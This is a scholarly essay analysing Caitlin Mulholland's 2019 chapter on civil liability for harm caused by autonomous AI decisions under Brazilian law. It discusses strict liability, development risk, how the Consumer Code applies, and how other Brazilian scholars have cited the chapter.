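# Caitlin Mulholland's 2019 chapter on autonomous AI decisions, imputability and civil liability

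## The chapter and the Brazilian liability law it starts from

*Responsabilidade civil e processos decisórios autônomos em sistemas de Inteligência Artificial (IA)* is a 2019 book chapter by the Brazilian civil-law scholar Caitlin Mulholland. It is about civil liability, the legal duty to compensate another person for harm, as distinct from criminal punishment. Mulholland asks who must pay when a machine-learning system causes harm through a decision that no human made.

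A driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian has done something wrong, and the pedestrian can sue. If a self-driving car does the same, there is no driver to blame, and the manufacturer that built the car and the taxi company that sent it out may both have taken every reasonable care. The pedestrian then bears the loss unless there is a legal ground for holding one of them liable anyway. The word *imputabilidade* (imputability) in the chapter's subtitle refers to whether, and on what ground, a harm is legally chargeable to a given person or entity.

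### The chapter, its author and its text

The chapter is on pages 325 to 348 of *Inteligência artificial e direito*, a collection edited by Frazão and Mulholland (2019) on the ethics and regulation of AI and liability for it. Thomson Reuters Brasil published it in São Paulo under its Revista dos Tribunais imprint. The second part of the book covers the liability of those who create and use AI systems. Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva open that part with a general chapter on the elements of civil liability. Mulholland's chapter comes next and narrows the subject to systems that make decisions on their own.

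Mulholland is an associate professor of law at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio), with a doctorate in civil law from the State University of Rio de Janeiro. Ten years before the chapter, Mulholland published a book on presumed causation, *A responsabilidade civil por presunção de causalidade*. Mulholland returned to the theme in an article on Brazil's AI bill, *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* (Mulholland, 2026).

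The chapter has five numbered parts and a list of references:

| Heading, in translation | First page, 2019 | First page, second edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 325 | 327 |
| 2. Total automation in decision-making processes in AI systems: concept and initial legal implications | 328 | 330 |
| 3. Harm caused by autonomous AIs: injustice of the harm, social solidarity and development risk | 333 | 335 |
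| 4. Between humans and non-humans: imputability and grounds for attributing liability for harm caused by autonomous AI | 336 | 338 |
| 5. Final considerations | 345 | 347 |
| References | 346 | 348 |

Part 4 takes up nine pages, more than parts 2 and 3 together. This suggests that Mulholland's main concern was who should be held liable and why, and that her account of what makes a system autonomous is background to that question.

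The publisher describes the second edition of Frazão and Mulholland's *Inteligência artificial e direito* as revised, updated and enlarged, but there is little sign that Mulholland's chapter changed. In the table of contents, its title and headings are the same and every page number is exactly two higher, so its length cannot have changed much. The shift comes from changes earlier in the book, where, for example, a chapter on a right to fair inferences grew by four pages. The revision also reworded headings in a chapter on administrative offences. Small changes of wording in Mulholland's chapter would not show in a table of contents, and readers following up a page reference to it need to check which edition is cited.

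The chapter does not appear to be openly available. The digital library of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's highest court for ordinary federal law, holds the contents pages of both editions, which establish the title, the order of topics and the length of each part. The public evidence of Mulholland's argument is second-hand, in passages that other scholars quote, often with page numbers. Ribeiro (2022), a dissertation at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, quotes a passage on development risk, the risk of a defect that scientific knowledge could not reveal when the product went on the market. In it, Mulholland uses the idea to assign liability to the "agentes empresariais que desenvolvem ou exploram a IA", the businesses that develop or exploit AI. Such quotations are good evidence of Mulholland's conclusions but much weaker evidence of the reasoning behind them or the objections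 Mulholland considered, for which there is no comparable record.

### Harm, causal link and fault

In an ordinary Brazilian damages claim the victim has to establish harm, a causal link and fault.

Harm comes first because, as Mulholland writes, there is no compensation without it. It may be financial, such as a hospital bill or lost earnings, or it may affect something without a price, such as privacy, liberty or reputation. Some harm goes uncompensated because it is too indirect or because it came from a chance event that nobody could have prevented.

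The causal link (*nexo causal*) is the connection between an act or activity and the harm. The usual starting point is article 403 of the Civil Code of 2002, which limits damages to actual losses and lost profits that follow from a breach "por efeito dela direto e imediato", by its direct and immediate effect (Câmara dos Deputados, 2002). The article is in the Code's rules on debtors who fail to perform, not in the title on civil liability, but Mulholland applies the same test to compensable harm in general. If the injured pedestrian is a singer, the hospital bill is a direct effect of the collision, but the losses of a bar that had expected a full house that night probably are not.

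The opening sentence of article 927 sets out fault-based liability (*responsabilidade subjetiva*), under which a person who causes harm to another by an unlawful act must repair it. Fault means intent or carelessness. The claimant normally bears the burden of proof, but judges may reverse it in some settings. Mulholland's examples are defective products and the irregular handling of personal data.

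The Code also makes some people liable for what others do. Article 932 covers parents for their minor children and employers for their employees, among others, and article 933 removes the need to prove that the parent or employer was at fault. Every case listed in article 932 concerns human conduct, so an AI system fits only by analogy. However, the Code already covers some harm that involves no human decision. Article 936 makes the owner or keeper of an animal liable for the harm it does, unless they prove that the victim was at fault or that the cause was *force majeure*, an event beyond anyone's control.

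### Liability without fault

Strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*) is liability without fault. Its broadest basis in Brazil is the sole paragraph of article 927, which lawyers call the general risk clause. It imposes a duty to repair harm regardless of fault ("independentemente de culpa") where a statute specifically provides for it, or where the activity normally carried out ("atividade normalmente desenvolvida") by the person who caused the harm involves, by its nature, a risk to the rights of others ("por sua natureza, risco para os direitos de outrem").

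According to a document on reform of the Code from the Senado Federal, the upper house, this clause is one of only two real innovations in the Code's articles on civil liability since the previous Code of 1916. The other lets judges reduce compensation that is far out of proportion to the fault. The clause doesn't list risky activities or set a threshold. It very likely covers running a fleet of driverless taxis but not a chatbot that gives out a shop's opening hours. For activities between those two, a court has to decide what the activity's "nature" is, and it has little experience of doing so for a new technology.

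The Consumer Code of 1990 has more detailed rules. Alece's *Código de Defesa do Consumidor* (2026), a reprint by the Ceará state legislature of the federal government's compiled text, gives them as they stood in December 2025. Under Article 12, which covers products, the manufacturer, producer, builder or importer is liable for harm caused by a defect, whether or not anyone was careless. The defect may lie in the design, the manufacture or poor information about use and risks. A product is defective when it lacks the "segurança que dele legitimamente se espera", the safety legitimately expected of it. Relevant circumstances include how the supplier presented it, what uses and risks were reasonable to expect, and when it went into circulation. A manufacturer avoids liability only by proving that it did not put the product on the market, that there was no defect, or that the consumer or a third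 party was exclusively to blame.

Article 14 applies much the same scheme to services. Its main exception concerns independent professionals, who are personally liable only for fault.

Several other provisions make these rules fit software fairly well. Under article 3 a product may be "material ou imaterial", so a defective product need not be tangible. Article 17 extends the protection to all victims of the event, so the pedestrian can rely on article 12 without having bought anything. Where a defective component caused the harm, article 25 makes its maker jointly liable with the firm that built it into the final product, which matters when one company trains a model and another sells the car.

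The Consumer Code does not obviously cover harm between businesses, such as when a factory's automated purchasing system ruins a supplier, but article 931 of the Civil Code may. Article 931 makes companies and individual entrepreneurs liable "independentemente de culpa pelos danos causados pelos produtos postos em circulação" (regardless of fault for harm caused by products put into circulation). It does not mention defects or list defences, and its only reservation is for other cases under special laws.

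Brazilian scholars disagree sharply about article 931. Pasqualotto and Scalzilli (2020), in *Desafios para regulação jurídica dos processos decisórios autônomos em sistemas de inteligência*, report that most of them reject it. Some think it is superfluous because article 12 of the Consumer Code already covers the same harm. Others think it goes too far because, read literally, it would make a company pay for any harm its product causes, even if the product has no defect. Both groups read a requirement of defect into the text. Pasqualotto and Scalzilli reply that article 931 would then have no cases of its own to cover. Some critics answer that it applies only to harm between businesses. Pasqualotto and Scalzilli accept even that limit, since banks, industry and public bodies are among the heaviest users of AI.

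They also argue that a consumer can invoke article 931, because article 7 of the Consumer Code preserves rights that consumers have under other laws. They have support from the Jornadas de Direito Civil, conferences of jurists that issue non-binding statements on how to read the Civil Code. According to one statement, article 931 applies with or without a consumer relationship.

Pasqualotto and Scalzilli treat the general risk clause, article 12 and article 931 as separate grounds, each capable of supporting strict liability for autonomous AI. The case for the first two is solid. But they stretch the text of article 931 when they align it with scholarship that requires no causal link at all. The article covers harm *caused by* products, so it is hard to see how a claimant could rely on it without showing causation in some form.

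### Why machine learning strains these rules

In conventional software a programmer writes the instructions, and a bad result usually comes from something a person wrote. In machine learning the developer supplies data and a procedure for finding patterns in them, and those patterns determine what the system does. The system may behave in a way that no programmer chose or foresaw; Pasqualotto and Scalzilli note that sometimes its behaviour becomes knowable only when the machine executes it. This weakens any claim based on fault, because carelessness implies a danger that a careful person would have noticed. The system is also often opaque, meaning that even its developers cannot reconstruct afterwards which inputs mattered or how they led to the result. A victim who has to prove a defect or a causal link therefore needs evidence that may not exist in any form a court could use. Mulholland,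 writing in 2026, regards proving causation as the most serious of these difficulties.

Pasqualotto and Scalzilli have a good answer to the point about foresight. They call the behaviour of such systems an "imprevisibilidade conhecida", a known unpredictability. Developers want autonomy because it solves problems efficiently, and they know that an autonomous system will sometimes surprise them, even if they cannot know how. That knowledge is a reason to treat the surprises as a risk of the business, as the general risk clause does, though it does little to show that a developer was careless in a particular case. Pasqualotto and Scalzilli add that a company earning money from the system can insure against the losses or build them into its prices.

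Opacity is harder to deal with, because strict liability removes the need to prove fault but not the need to prove causation. Suppose an automated triage system sends a patient home and the patient gets worse. Under strict liability, the patient does not have to prove that the clinic was careless in buying or using the system. Someone still has to prove that the decision to send the patient home, and not simply the illness, caused the harm.

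## The argument: from autonomous decisions to company liability

Mulholland concludes that the law can charge the businesses behind an autonomous AI system with the harm it does. The chapter's headings, together with the passages that other scholars cite, give the argument roughly this shape:

1. Some AI systems make decisions that no human takes or reviews (pages 328 to 333). This is an inference from the heading of part 2, on total automation.
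2. The harm that follows can be unjust, and so deserve compensation, even if nobody was careless (pages 333 to 336). This is an inference from the heading of part 3, which puts unjust harm beside social solidarity and development risk.
3. To charge anyone, the law must first classify autonomous AI as a subject, an unpersonified entity, a non-human subject, a product or a service (page 341). Fonseca (2021), in *Delineamentos jurídico-dogmáticos da inteligência artificial e seus impactos no instituto da responsabilidade*, reports this claim.
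4. Development risk, justified by social solidarity, can ground the liability of the businesses that develop or exploit the system (page 335). Here there is a direct quotation from Mulholland.

Those businesses therefore pay whether or not they were careless. The point about carelessness is also an inference, but a fairly safe one, because invoking a risk that nobody could have discovered would serve little purpose if the victim still had to prove carelessness.

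The order of the last two steps is a guess, because development risk comes up six pages before the list of classifications. Mulholland may have proposed company liability first and then asked whether it would still apply if the law came to classify AI as something other than a product. A company is liable for its products, but it is much less clear that it would be liable for an independent legal subject.

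### Full delegation

In the chapter, an AI system is autonomous in a technical sense when someone has delegated a decision to it completely, so that no human makes or reviews that decision. The argument does not require the system to also have moral agency, which is the capacity to understand a reason for not doing something and to answer for ignoring it.

A thermostat is also autonomous by this definition, but thermostats cause no difficulty in liability law. Full delegation creates a liability problem only when the system also learns, so that its builders cannot list in advance what it will do.

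Full delegation is also hard to identify. Pasqualotto and Scalzilli describe the six-level scale that German carmakers use for driving automation. The driver is mainly in control at levels 0 to 2 and the vehicle at levels 3 to 5, but the car can make a whole journey without human help only at levels 4 and 5. A crash at level 3 may therefore still involve a driver who should have taken over. The distinction is less clear in an office. A clerk who approves 400 automated loan refusals a day is formally reviewing them, which would take the system outside Mulholland's definition, although the applicants are no better off than if nobody had reviewed the refusals.

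### Unjust harm, causation and imputability

Tepedino and Silva (2019), in their journal article *Desafios da inteligência artificial em matéria de responsabilidade civil*, distinguish unlawful conduct from unlawful harm. Unlawful conduct matters for fault, while unlawful harm, or unjust harm (*dano injusto*), matters under strict liability as well. To find unjust harm, a court has to weigh the interests on both sides and decide whether the victim should have to bear the harm. A café that loses customers to a better café next door has suffered harm that is not unjust, whereas a pedestrian's broken leg is unjust harm even if everyone involved behaved well. The second step is therefore the safest part of the argument, since strict liability already depends on the idea of unjust harm.

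Once the harm is found to be unjust, the law must still decide who should pay for it. This is the question of imputability, which differs from causation. If a seven-year-old kicks a ball through a neighbour's window, the child caused the damage, but the law holds the parents liable. An autonomous system can be part of the cause, but it has no money or legal duties, so the law has to look for a person or company behind it. Tepedino and Silva likewise conclude that, in cases of fault, the court should examine the conduct of the person responsible for the robot, not the robot's.

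### Who would pay under each classification

Only Mulholland's list of categories is on record, so the consequences in this table come from general Brazilian law.

| Classification | Who would probably pay | Closest existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The AI system, from assets or insurance in its own name | A company |
| Unpersonified entity | A pool of assets that someone has set aside for the system | A dead person's estate, which can be sued although it is not a legal person |
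| Non-human subject | The owner or keeper | An animal |
| Product | The manufacturer, producer, builder or importer | Article 12 of the Consumer Code |
| Service | The firms that supply the service | Article 14 of the Consumer Code |

The best-known proposal to make AI a legal subject came from the European Parliament. In a resolution of February 2017, it asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The plan also included compulsory registration and insurance, and Pasqualotto and Scalzilli welcome it as good for victims. The EU did not adopt the idea. In October 2020, the Parliament concluded in a resolution on civil liability for AI that AI systems did not need legal personality, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 does not create it.

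It is hard to see what victims lost. A robot has only the money that a company gives it, so the company would pay either way. Separate personality might let the company pay less by limiting the claim to the robot's own assets. The useful part of the plan was the insurance, which does not require personality. Faria, in a dissertation at Mulholland's university, examines insurance, compensation funds and segregated assets as additions to ordinary civil liability.

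Some scholars compare AI to animals because both have a kind of intelligence and are unpredictable. Tepedino and Silva report the objection that an algorithm is closer to rational thought than to instinct. This objection seems beside the point, because a dog's owner is liable for harm it causes on the ground that they keep it, and the same reason applies to someone who keeps a robot, however it "thinks".

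Tepedino and Silva's own position makes much of this classification unnecessary. They argue that new questions do not always need new legal solutions, and that ordinary liability law, read in the light of the Constitution, can deal with harm from autonomous systems. They oppose a separate "lex robotica", or law of robots, partly because talk of gaps in the law can hurt the victims it is meant to help by making their claims look weaker. They do accept that new legislation will sometimes be indispensable.

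They are right about the first three categories, at least for now. Robots have no legal personality in Brazil, and a court has no obvious way to give them any. That leaves product and service, which the Consumer Code treats almost identically. Mulholland's question matters more outside consumer law. In the earlier example, a factory's purchasing system ruins a supplier. If the factory built the system for its own use, it has neither put a product into circulation nor provided the supplier with a service. The supplier would have to rely on the general risk clause or prove fault.

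### Development risk as a ground for liability

The typical case of development risk is a drug with a side effect that no test could have detected at the time. Lawyers use the term to argue for opposite results. Tepedino and Silva introduce it as an argument against holding a software developer liable, because the developer used the safest technology known at the time, while Mulholland uses it to argue that the developer should be liable. The term only describes a situation, and a legal system has to decide who bears the loss.

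Article 7(e) of the European Communities' 1985 product liability directive excused producers who could prove that, when the product went into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to detect the defect. *Responsabilidade pelo risco de desenvolvimento* (2006), a Brazilian law review article, describes this rule and the worry that consumers may become guinea pigs for products still in development.

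Brazil's Consumer Code has no such defence. Souza Netto, Guilherme and Garcel start from this absence in *A responsabilidade civil pelos riscos do desenvolvimento no ordenamento jurídico brasileiro*. The closed list of defences in article 12 is a strong argument against adding another. A manufacturer can reply that the same article requires courts to consider when the product went into circulation, and that nobody can legitimately expect more safety than was scientifically possible at the time. But the test concerns the safety that the public may expect, and people who take a pill do not base their expectations on the state of pharmacology.

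Article 931 of the Civil Code provides some further support for Mulholland's argument. In statement 43 of the first Jornada de Direito Civil, the jurists agreed that liability under that article includes development risks.

Stronger support came a year after the chapter, from the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ). In Recurso Especial 1.774.372/RS (2020), the court held the manufacturer of Sifrol, a drug for Parkinson's disease, liable after a patient who took it developed a gambling compulsion. The court treated a development risk as a defect present in the product from its conception, even if nobody can detect it then. It therefore classed the risk as *fortuito interno* (internal fortuity), an unforeseen event that belongs to the ordinary risks of the business and does not excuse the manufacturer. *Caso SIFROL e riscos do desenvolvimento* (2021) is one of the academic comments on the ruling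 as a development-risk case. Gregório, writing about Covid-19 vaccines, finds the same tendency in the STJ but describes the question as still controversial in the private sector.

The Sifrol ruling is hard to apply directly to AI because the drug's chemistry stayed the same after it left the factory, whereas a learning system can change after sale. A court following the ruling would have to locate the defect in the system's original capacity to learn or in the lack of limits on that capacity.

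Social solidarity is supposed to explain why the company should bear this risk. The 1988 Constitution makes a free, just and solidary society one of the Republic's aims, and private lawyers use the principle to justify spreading the burden of harm instead of leaving it with the victim. Luiz Augusto da Silva, writing about consumer products, makes a similar argument from "equality in the face of progress", which roughly means that if everyone gains from progress, the few people it injures should not bear the burden alone.

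Solidarity is a good reason to compensate the victim, but not a reason why the company in particular should pay. The public also gains from progress, so it could pay instead. Brazil did something similar when the State took on liability for adverse effects of the Covid-19 vaccines it bought. Mulholland needs a further premise to get from solidarity to company liability, probably Pasqualotto and Scalzilli's point about insurance and prices. That point is sensible, but it comes from an idea about who can best bear a loss, and solidarity alone does not establish it.

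### An invented example: the delivery robot

Suppose a supermarket buys a delivery robot that keeps learning from its trips after it is sold. After two months, the robot starts going down a wheelchair ramp because that route is forty seconds faster. Nobody programmed this route, and it never came up in testing. The robot then hits a pedestrian at the foot of the ramp and breaks her ankle.

If she has to prove fault, she will probably lose, because the manufacturer tested the robot properly and the supermarket maintained it. Her best hope is that the trip log shows a week of near misses on the ramp that the supermarket ignored, which would be ordinary carelessness.

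Article 12 of the Consumer Code is much better for her. It protects bystanders, and people can legitimately expect a delivery robot not to run them over. The manufacturer will answer that the robot was sound when it left the factory and learned the behaviour later. This is a real difficulty because, as Tepedino and Silva point out, there is only a thin line between harm from a defective autonomous system and harm from one without a defect. However, the manufacturer must prove that there was no defect, and a robot that can learn to speed down wheelchair ramps, with nothing to stop it, arguably had a design defect from the start.

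The pedestrian could use the general risk clause to seek compensation from the supermarket, which runs the robot. Tepedino and Silva favour applying the clause to AI in principle, but they warn against doing so indiscriminately and want courts to look at each activity, system and setting. They also describe an apparent paradox, that driverless cars may reduce the total number of accidents and still injure people whom a human driver would never have hit. Similarly, if the supermarket's robots replaced vans, its deliveries may have become safer overall, and the pedestrian would have to base the claim on the new danger on the pavement. With a light, slow robot, that claim could succeed or fail.

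Development risk matters only if the manufacturer tries to avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the danger when it sold the robot. That defence might have worked under the 1985 European directive, but in Brazil it would probably fail after Sifrol, and the pedestrian would recover damages under article 12.

In this example, article 12 makes the manufacturer liable, and development risk only removes an excuse. Mulholland's claim that development risk can *ground* liability is too strong if it means that the theory can work without a rule such as article 12, article 931 or the risk clause. Mulholland also applies the theory to businesses that exploit AI, as well as those that develop it, but it fits the supermarket badly because a business that only uses a robot has no science to keep up with and no design to correct. The risk clause, or the rules on defective services,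 would be a more natural basis for holding such a business liable.

### Whether learned behaviour is an undiscoverable defect

The manufacturer would struggle to prove that the danger was undiscoverable anyway. Its engineers could not have foreseen the ramp specifically, but they knew that the robot would find untested routes. This is the "known unpredictability" that Pasqualotto and Scalzilli describe. It is a problem for Mulholland's fourth step because a risk the makers know about isn't a development risk in the strict sense.

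Whether a risk was discoverable depends on how one describes it. No one could have discovered that the robot would use the ramp at the clinic, but it was obvious that the robot would sometimes choose an unsafe route. The broader description seems better, since a drug company can't call a known side effect undiscoverable just because it couldn't predict which patient would suffer it. There may still be true development risks in AI, such as a kind of failure that no researcher had yet imagined, but ordinary surprises from a learning system are not among them.

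The development gap (*lacuna do desenvolvimento*), a category from product liability law, fits these surprises better. It covers a danger that was known at the time of sale but that nobody yet knew how to remove. The difference would matter under the 1985 European rule, which excused only undetectable defects, but it matters less under the Consumer Code, which lists neither situation as a defence. Tepedino and Silva suggest that unpredictability may be a false problem if lawyers frame it badly, because the law can allocate a risk whether or not anyone foresaw the particular accident.

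Foresight could still help the manufacturer if it warns consumers of the risk. In the STJ's *Recurso Especial nº 1.402.929*, a patient had taken Novalgina, a common painkiller, and developed Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. The court accepted that the drug had caused the illness but found no defect, because the risk was inherent in the product and disclosed in the leaflet. A robot maker could try the same argument by warning in the manual that the robot will sometimes behave unexpectedly. Pasqualotto and Scalzilli want suppliers to tell consumers about this risk, which is good advice but would also help suppliers build a defence.

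The defence might work against the supermarket, which had the manual and chose to buy the robot, but it should not work against the pedestrian, who never saw a warning and had no chance to decide whether to take the risk.

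## How Brazilian scholars have cited the chapter

At least three Brazilian works cite Mulholland's chapter. Fonseca cites it three times and Ribeiro quotes it once. *A securitização dos danos causados por inteligência artificial* (Salles and Costa, 2023), which argues for compulsory insurance, cites it once. The page numbers below refer to the 2019 edition.

| Page | Cited by | What the citing work takes from it | Response |
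|---|---|---|---|
| 335 | Ribeiro | Development risk as a ground for charging businesses | Lists it among proposed solutions, then criticises the literature in general |
| 339–340 | Salles and Costa | The weakness of the analogy with liability for things | Raise no objection, and turn to the general risk clause |
| 340 | Fonseca | The same weakness | Agrees |
| 341 | Fonseca | The need to classify autonomous AI | Agrees, and classifies AI as a legal object |
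| 344 | Fonseca | Studies that favour fault-based liability for flawed algorithms | Rejects the view in those studies |

Four of the five citations are to part 4 of the chapter, on imputability. All three works cite Mulholland mainly on who should pay, rather than on what makes a system autonomous.

### Classifying autonomous AI

In a footnote, Fonseca places Mulholland between Tepedino and Silva, who think ordinary liability law can cope, and Ana Elisabete Ferreira, who argued in a Portuguese journal in 2016 that current law is not ready for this kind of harm. Fonseca describes Mulholland as finding the elements of liability hard to establish and wanting to fit autonomous AI into an existing legal category.

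Mulholland probably disagrees with Tepedino and Silva less than this suggests. A lawyer who classifies a robot as a product and applies the Consumer Code is using ordinary liability law. Only the "non-human subject" on Mulholland's list would clearly require new liability rules.

Fonseca agrees that classification should come before liability, and she classifies AI as a legal object (*bem jurídico*), something people can have rights over but that has no rights itself. One of her reasons is that every system starts from instructions that a programmer or user gave it. This reason is not very convincing, because she also lists autonomy and unpredictability among the features that make a system intelligent.

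Her argument from human dignity is better. If abilities such as reasoning decided who counts as a person in law, people in a coma could lose their protection. Companies are the obvious counterexample, because they have legal personality without any human abilities. Fonseca replies that a company's personality serves the people behind it, largely by separating their assets from the company's, and was never meant to protect victims.

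She also considers a compromise from the German scholar Jan-Erik Schirmer, based on *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. Schirmer compares legal capacity to a jar of sweets. A human being starts with a full jar, and the law must justify taking any sweet out. An AI system would start with an empty jar, and the law would have to justify each right or duty it put in. Fonseca finds the idea original but prefers to keep AI as an object, to preserve a unified legal order.

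Her answer does not settle who is liable, because a legal object can be either a product or a thing in someone's custody. She still has to consider fault, the general risk clause, the Consumer Code and insurance one by one. This is some evidence that classification matters less than Mulholland implies on page 341, at least once legal personality for robots is ruled out.

### Animals, buildings and employees

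The citations of pages 339 and 340 report Mulholland's objection to treating an AI system like the things in articles 936 to 938 of the Civil Code. These articles cover animals, buildings that collapse because the owner neglected obvious repairs, and objects that fall or that someone throws from a home. Salles and Costa explain that the person responsible pays because they have the power to control the thing and manage its risks. Mulholland argues that nobody has this control over an autonomous system.

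Mulholland adds that it is hard to show that a system that makes its own decisions is dangerous or defective, and therefore hard to foresee the harm and manage it efficiently. Fonseca presents this as true even if the law treats AI as a product or service. This may be why Mulholland turned to development risk instead of relying on ordinary product liability alone. But the difficulty is smaller under the Consumer Code, where the manufacturer has the burden of proof on defects.

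The argument about control seems only partly right. The owner of a delivery robot may be unable to predict its route, but can decide where it operates, cap its speed and switch it off. A dog's owner does not choose when the dog bites, either. If liability rests on power over the risk, the owner of an autonomous system often has a good deal of that power. The argument is much stronger for someone who buys a sealed product and can only turn it on or off.

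Fonseca finds a more promising comparison in a 2019 report in which a European Commission expert group likens autonomous systems to human assistants. Under this approach, if a surgical robot malfunctions in a way nobody could have predicted and injures a patient, the hospital could be liable even if it took every possible care, as it would be for a human assistant. Fonseca finds the policy argument convincing because an employer benefits from delegating work whether a person or a machine does it.

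This comparison fits full delegation better than the one with animals, because employers are routinely liable for decisions they did not make or review. But an employer normally answers for an employee who did something wrong, and a robot cannot be careless, so it is unclear what standard the robot should be held to. The expert group would judge it mainly by the standard accepted for human assistants, which works for a clumsy surgical robot but is less helpful where machines already outperform people.

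### Fault, strict liability and insurance

Fonseca reports that on page 344 Mulholland cites studies that would base liability on fault in writing the algorithms, because everything the system later teaches itself starts from them. Fonseca does not say that Mulholland agreed with these studies. She calls theirs a minority view and objects that it would put a disproportionate burden on programmers, who might have to pay for harm they had no chance to prevent.

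Under fault-based liability, a programmer who could not have prevented the harm would normally pay nothing. Fonseca's objection would instead be a good reason not to impose strict liability on individual programmers, since strict liability can make people pay for harm they could not prevent. Her stronger argument against fault-based liability is that so many people contribute to an AI system, and its workings are so complex, that a victim will rarely be able to trace the harm to one person's carelessness.

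She also reports the American law professor Ryan Abbott's argument that a supplier should be judged under fault-based rules if it can show that its autonomous system is safer than an average person. Abbott would offer this as a reward for building safer technology. People injured by such a system would then find it harder to recover compensation.

Salles and Costa move from Mulholland's objection about control to the general risk clause. They think the clause can cover AI in principle, provided that courts consider how dangerous the particular system is. They don't expect this to be enough, because it doesn't settle causation or whom to sue.

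For the causal link, they rely on Mulholland's 2006 doctoral thesis on presumed causation. They cite it to show that a presumption of fact depends on a judge's assessment of probability, based on the facts of the case and experience of similar ones. They regard such a presumption as a possible solution for AI, since victims usually lack the expertise to prove what a system did, while developers are better placed to understand the risk and spread its cost. They rely less on the 2019 chapter, which they use only to rule out an alternative.

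Salles and Costa mainly propose insurance, which they justify by social solidarity. Solidarity fits insurance more easily than it fits Mulholland's idea of company liability, because insurance spreads the loss over many people. They would make the manufacturer buy the policy because, they argue, it profits most and can pass the cost on through its prices. A compensation fund would pay for harm that the insurance did not cover.

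Fonseca is more doubtful. Citing a 2020 chapter by Mulholland and Bianca Kremer, she acknowledges that insurance and funds are often seen as the best technical solution. But she warns that they may weaken the incentive to prevent harm and make AI more expensive for consumers. Salles and Costa expect insurance to improve safety, since brands with more accidents would pay higher premiums and have to charge more. This would work only if insurers knew which robots were dangerous, and Salles and Costa concede that there are no claims statistics for AI yet. For now, Fonseca's worry about incentives seems justified.

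### Ribeiro's criticisms of the literature

Ribeiro introduces the quotation from page 335 with the verb *aventa* (roughly, "puts forward"), which is weaker than saying that Mulholland adopts the idea. Without the rest of the chapter, it is safer to read the passage on development risk as a proposal than as a settled position.

Ribeiro names Mulholland and Eduardo Magrani among scholars who have tried to reconcile autonomous AI with liability law. Magrani and two co-authors favour strict liability because it protects victims better. Samir Chopra and Laurence White defend strict liability for owners or users on economic grounds, since people would then use AI only when its benefits exceeded its social costs. Unlike social solidarity, their argument gives a reason for making the business pay.

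Ribeiro then criticises the literature for imagining robots with near-human abilities and exceptional autonomy. The dissertation borrows the example of the "Turk" from Carlos Affonso Souza and Vinicius Padrão. This eighteenth-century chess-playing machine amazed the courts of Europe until it emerged that a person was hiding inside. Lawyers who take their idea of AI from films may be making a similar mistake. But Ribeiro accepts that law designed only for today's technology would soon be out of date.

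Little of this criticism applies to Mulholland's central problem. A bank that lets software refuse loans without human review has fully delegated the decision, whether or not the software resembles a person. The criticism applies more strongly to the list of classifications on page 341, since "subject" and "non-human subject" make most sense for a very advanced robot, but listing an option is not the same as recommending it. Mulholland has also largely accepted the lesson of the Turk, that there may be a person behind the machine, because the proposal on page 335 makes businesses, not robots, pay.

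The AI agents of 2026 weaken the criticism further. They write and run software, use websites and carry out long tasks without anyone approving each step. If a company lets an agent manage its supply contracts and the agent cancels the wrong one, the supplier is harmed by the kind of autonomous decision Mulholland had in mind. Warning lawyers against exaggerating what AI could do was reasonable in 2022, but underestimating it is now at least as dangerous. Ribeiro's warning is still a good argument against making robots legal persons, because greater capability doesn't give an agent money of its own.

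Ribeiro mainly criticizes scholars for treating AI as a single technology and so overlooking differences in use, complexity and risk. Fonseca similarly writes that "não existe apenas uma IA" (there is not just one AI) and that different systems need different legal treatment.

This fits Mulholland's chapter better. Mulholland limits the subject to fully autonomous systems, but these include both a film recommender and a surgical robot. The quoted passage on development risk covers businesses that develop or exploit AI, without distinguishing dangerous uses from harmless ones.

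A single rule need not be a bad one, however. Article 12 of the Consumer Code applies to both kettles and cars, and the test of legitimately expected safety accounts for the difference between them. The general risk clause is selective too. Ribeiro's criticism would be serious if Mulholland wanted development risk to create liability without either limit, but the quotation does not show whether she did. In any case, Mulholland (2026) defends a scheme that varies with the risk of the system.

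### Related works and academic ties

Pasqualotto and Scalzilli do not cite Mulholland's chapter; the only one they cite from the 2019 book is Frazão's. Their title shares the phrase "processos decisórios autônomos em sistemas de inteligência artificial" with hers almost word for word, and they also discuss imputability and the grounds for liability. These similarities may come from the field's common vocabulary, and it would be wrong to count their article as support for Mulholland or as a response to her.

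*Desafios do direito diante dos problemas decorrentes da ascensão da inteligência artificial* (Viegas and Ferraz, 2024), a discussion paper from the Senate's legislative advisory service, cites Fabrício Polido's chapter from the same book but not Mulholland's. The paper does not represent the Senate's official position. The copy in the Superior Tribunal de Justiça's digital library is not a judicial citation. The confirmed citations all date from 2021 to 2023, and none is in a court decision.

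Viegas and Ferraz raise a question close to Mulholland's. They hold that people can be responsible only for acts they control, and ask how anyone could then be responsible for AI that escapes human control. They look to the courts, especially the Supreme Court, to find an answer in constitutional principles. Their premise is too strong for civil liability, as the Brazilian rules on employers and defective products show.

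The three works that cite the chapter come from outside Mulholland's university. Fonseca was a doctoral student at the University of São Paulo, and Ribeiro wrote at the Federal University of Minas Gerais. Raquel Bellini Salles teaches at the Federal University of Juiz de Fora, although she, like Mulholland, took her doctorate in civil law at the State University of Rio de Janeiro.

Mulholland has closer ties to two other dissertations on AI and civil liability. She was one of the examiners of Coutinho's *A proteção da vítima de danos causados por uma inteligência artificial*, which the University of Brasília approved in February 2022. She probably supervised Faria's dissertation, since its abstract gives her name directly after Faria's. These ties show that Mulholland has influenced the field through teaching and examining as well as through her publications, but they are not evidence that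 either dissertation relies on the chapter.

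## What Mulholland argued by 2026

Mulholland's 2026 article in *Revista Estudos Institucionais* is about Bill 2338/2023, Brazil's proposed general law on AI. She thinks the bill would deal badly with harm from autonomous systems, because it mostly sends courts back to the Civil Code and the Consumer Code. Parts of the article first appeared in 2025 as a chapter in another collection, where the subtitle presented it as a critique of the bill's current wording. She lists the 2019 book among the article's references but never cites her own chapter from it in the notes.

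Who should pay is still one of her questions. Much more of the argument, though, is now about how a victim could prove anything.

### Algorithmic harm and algorithmic causation

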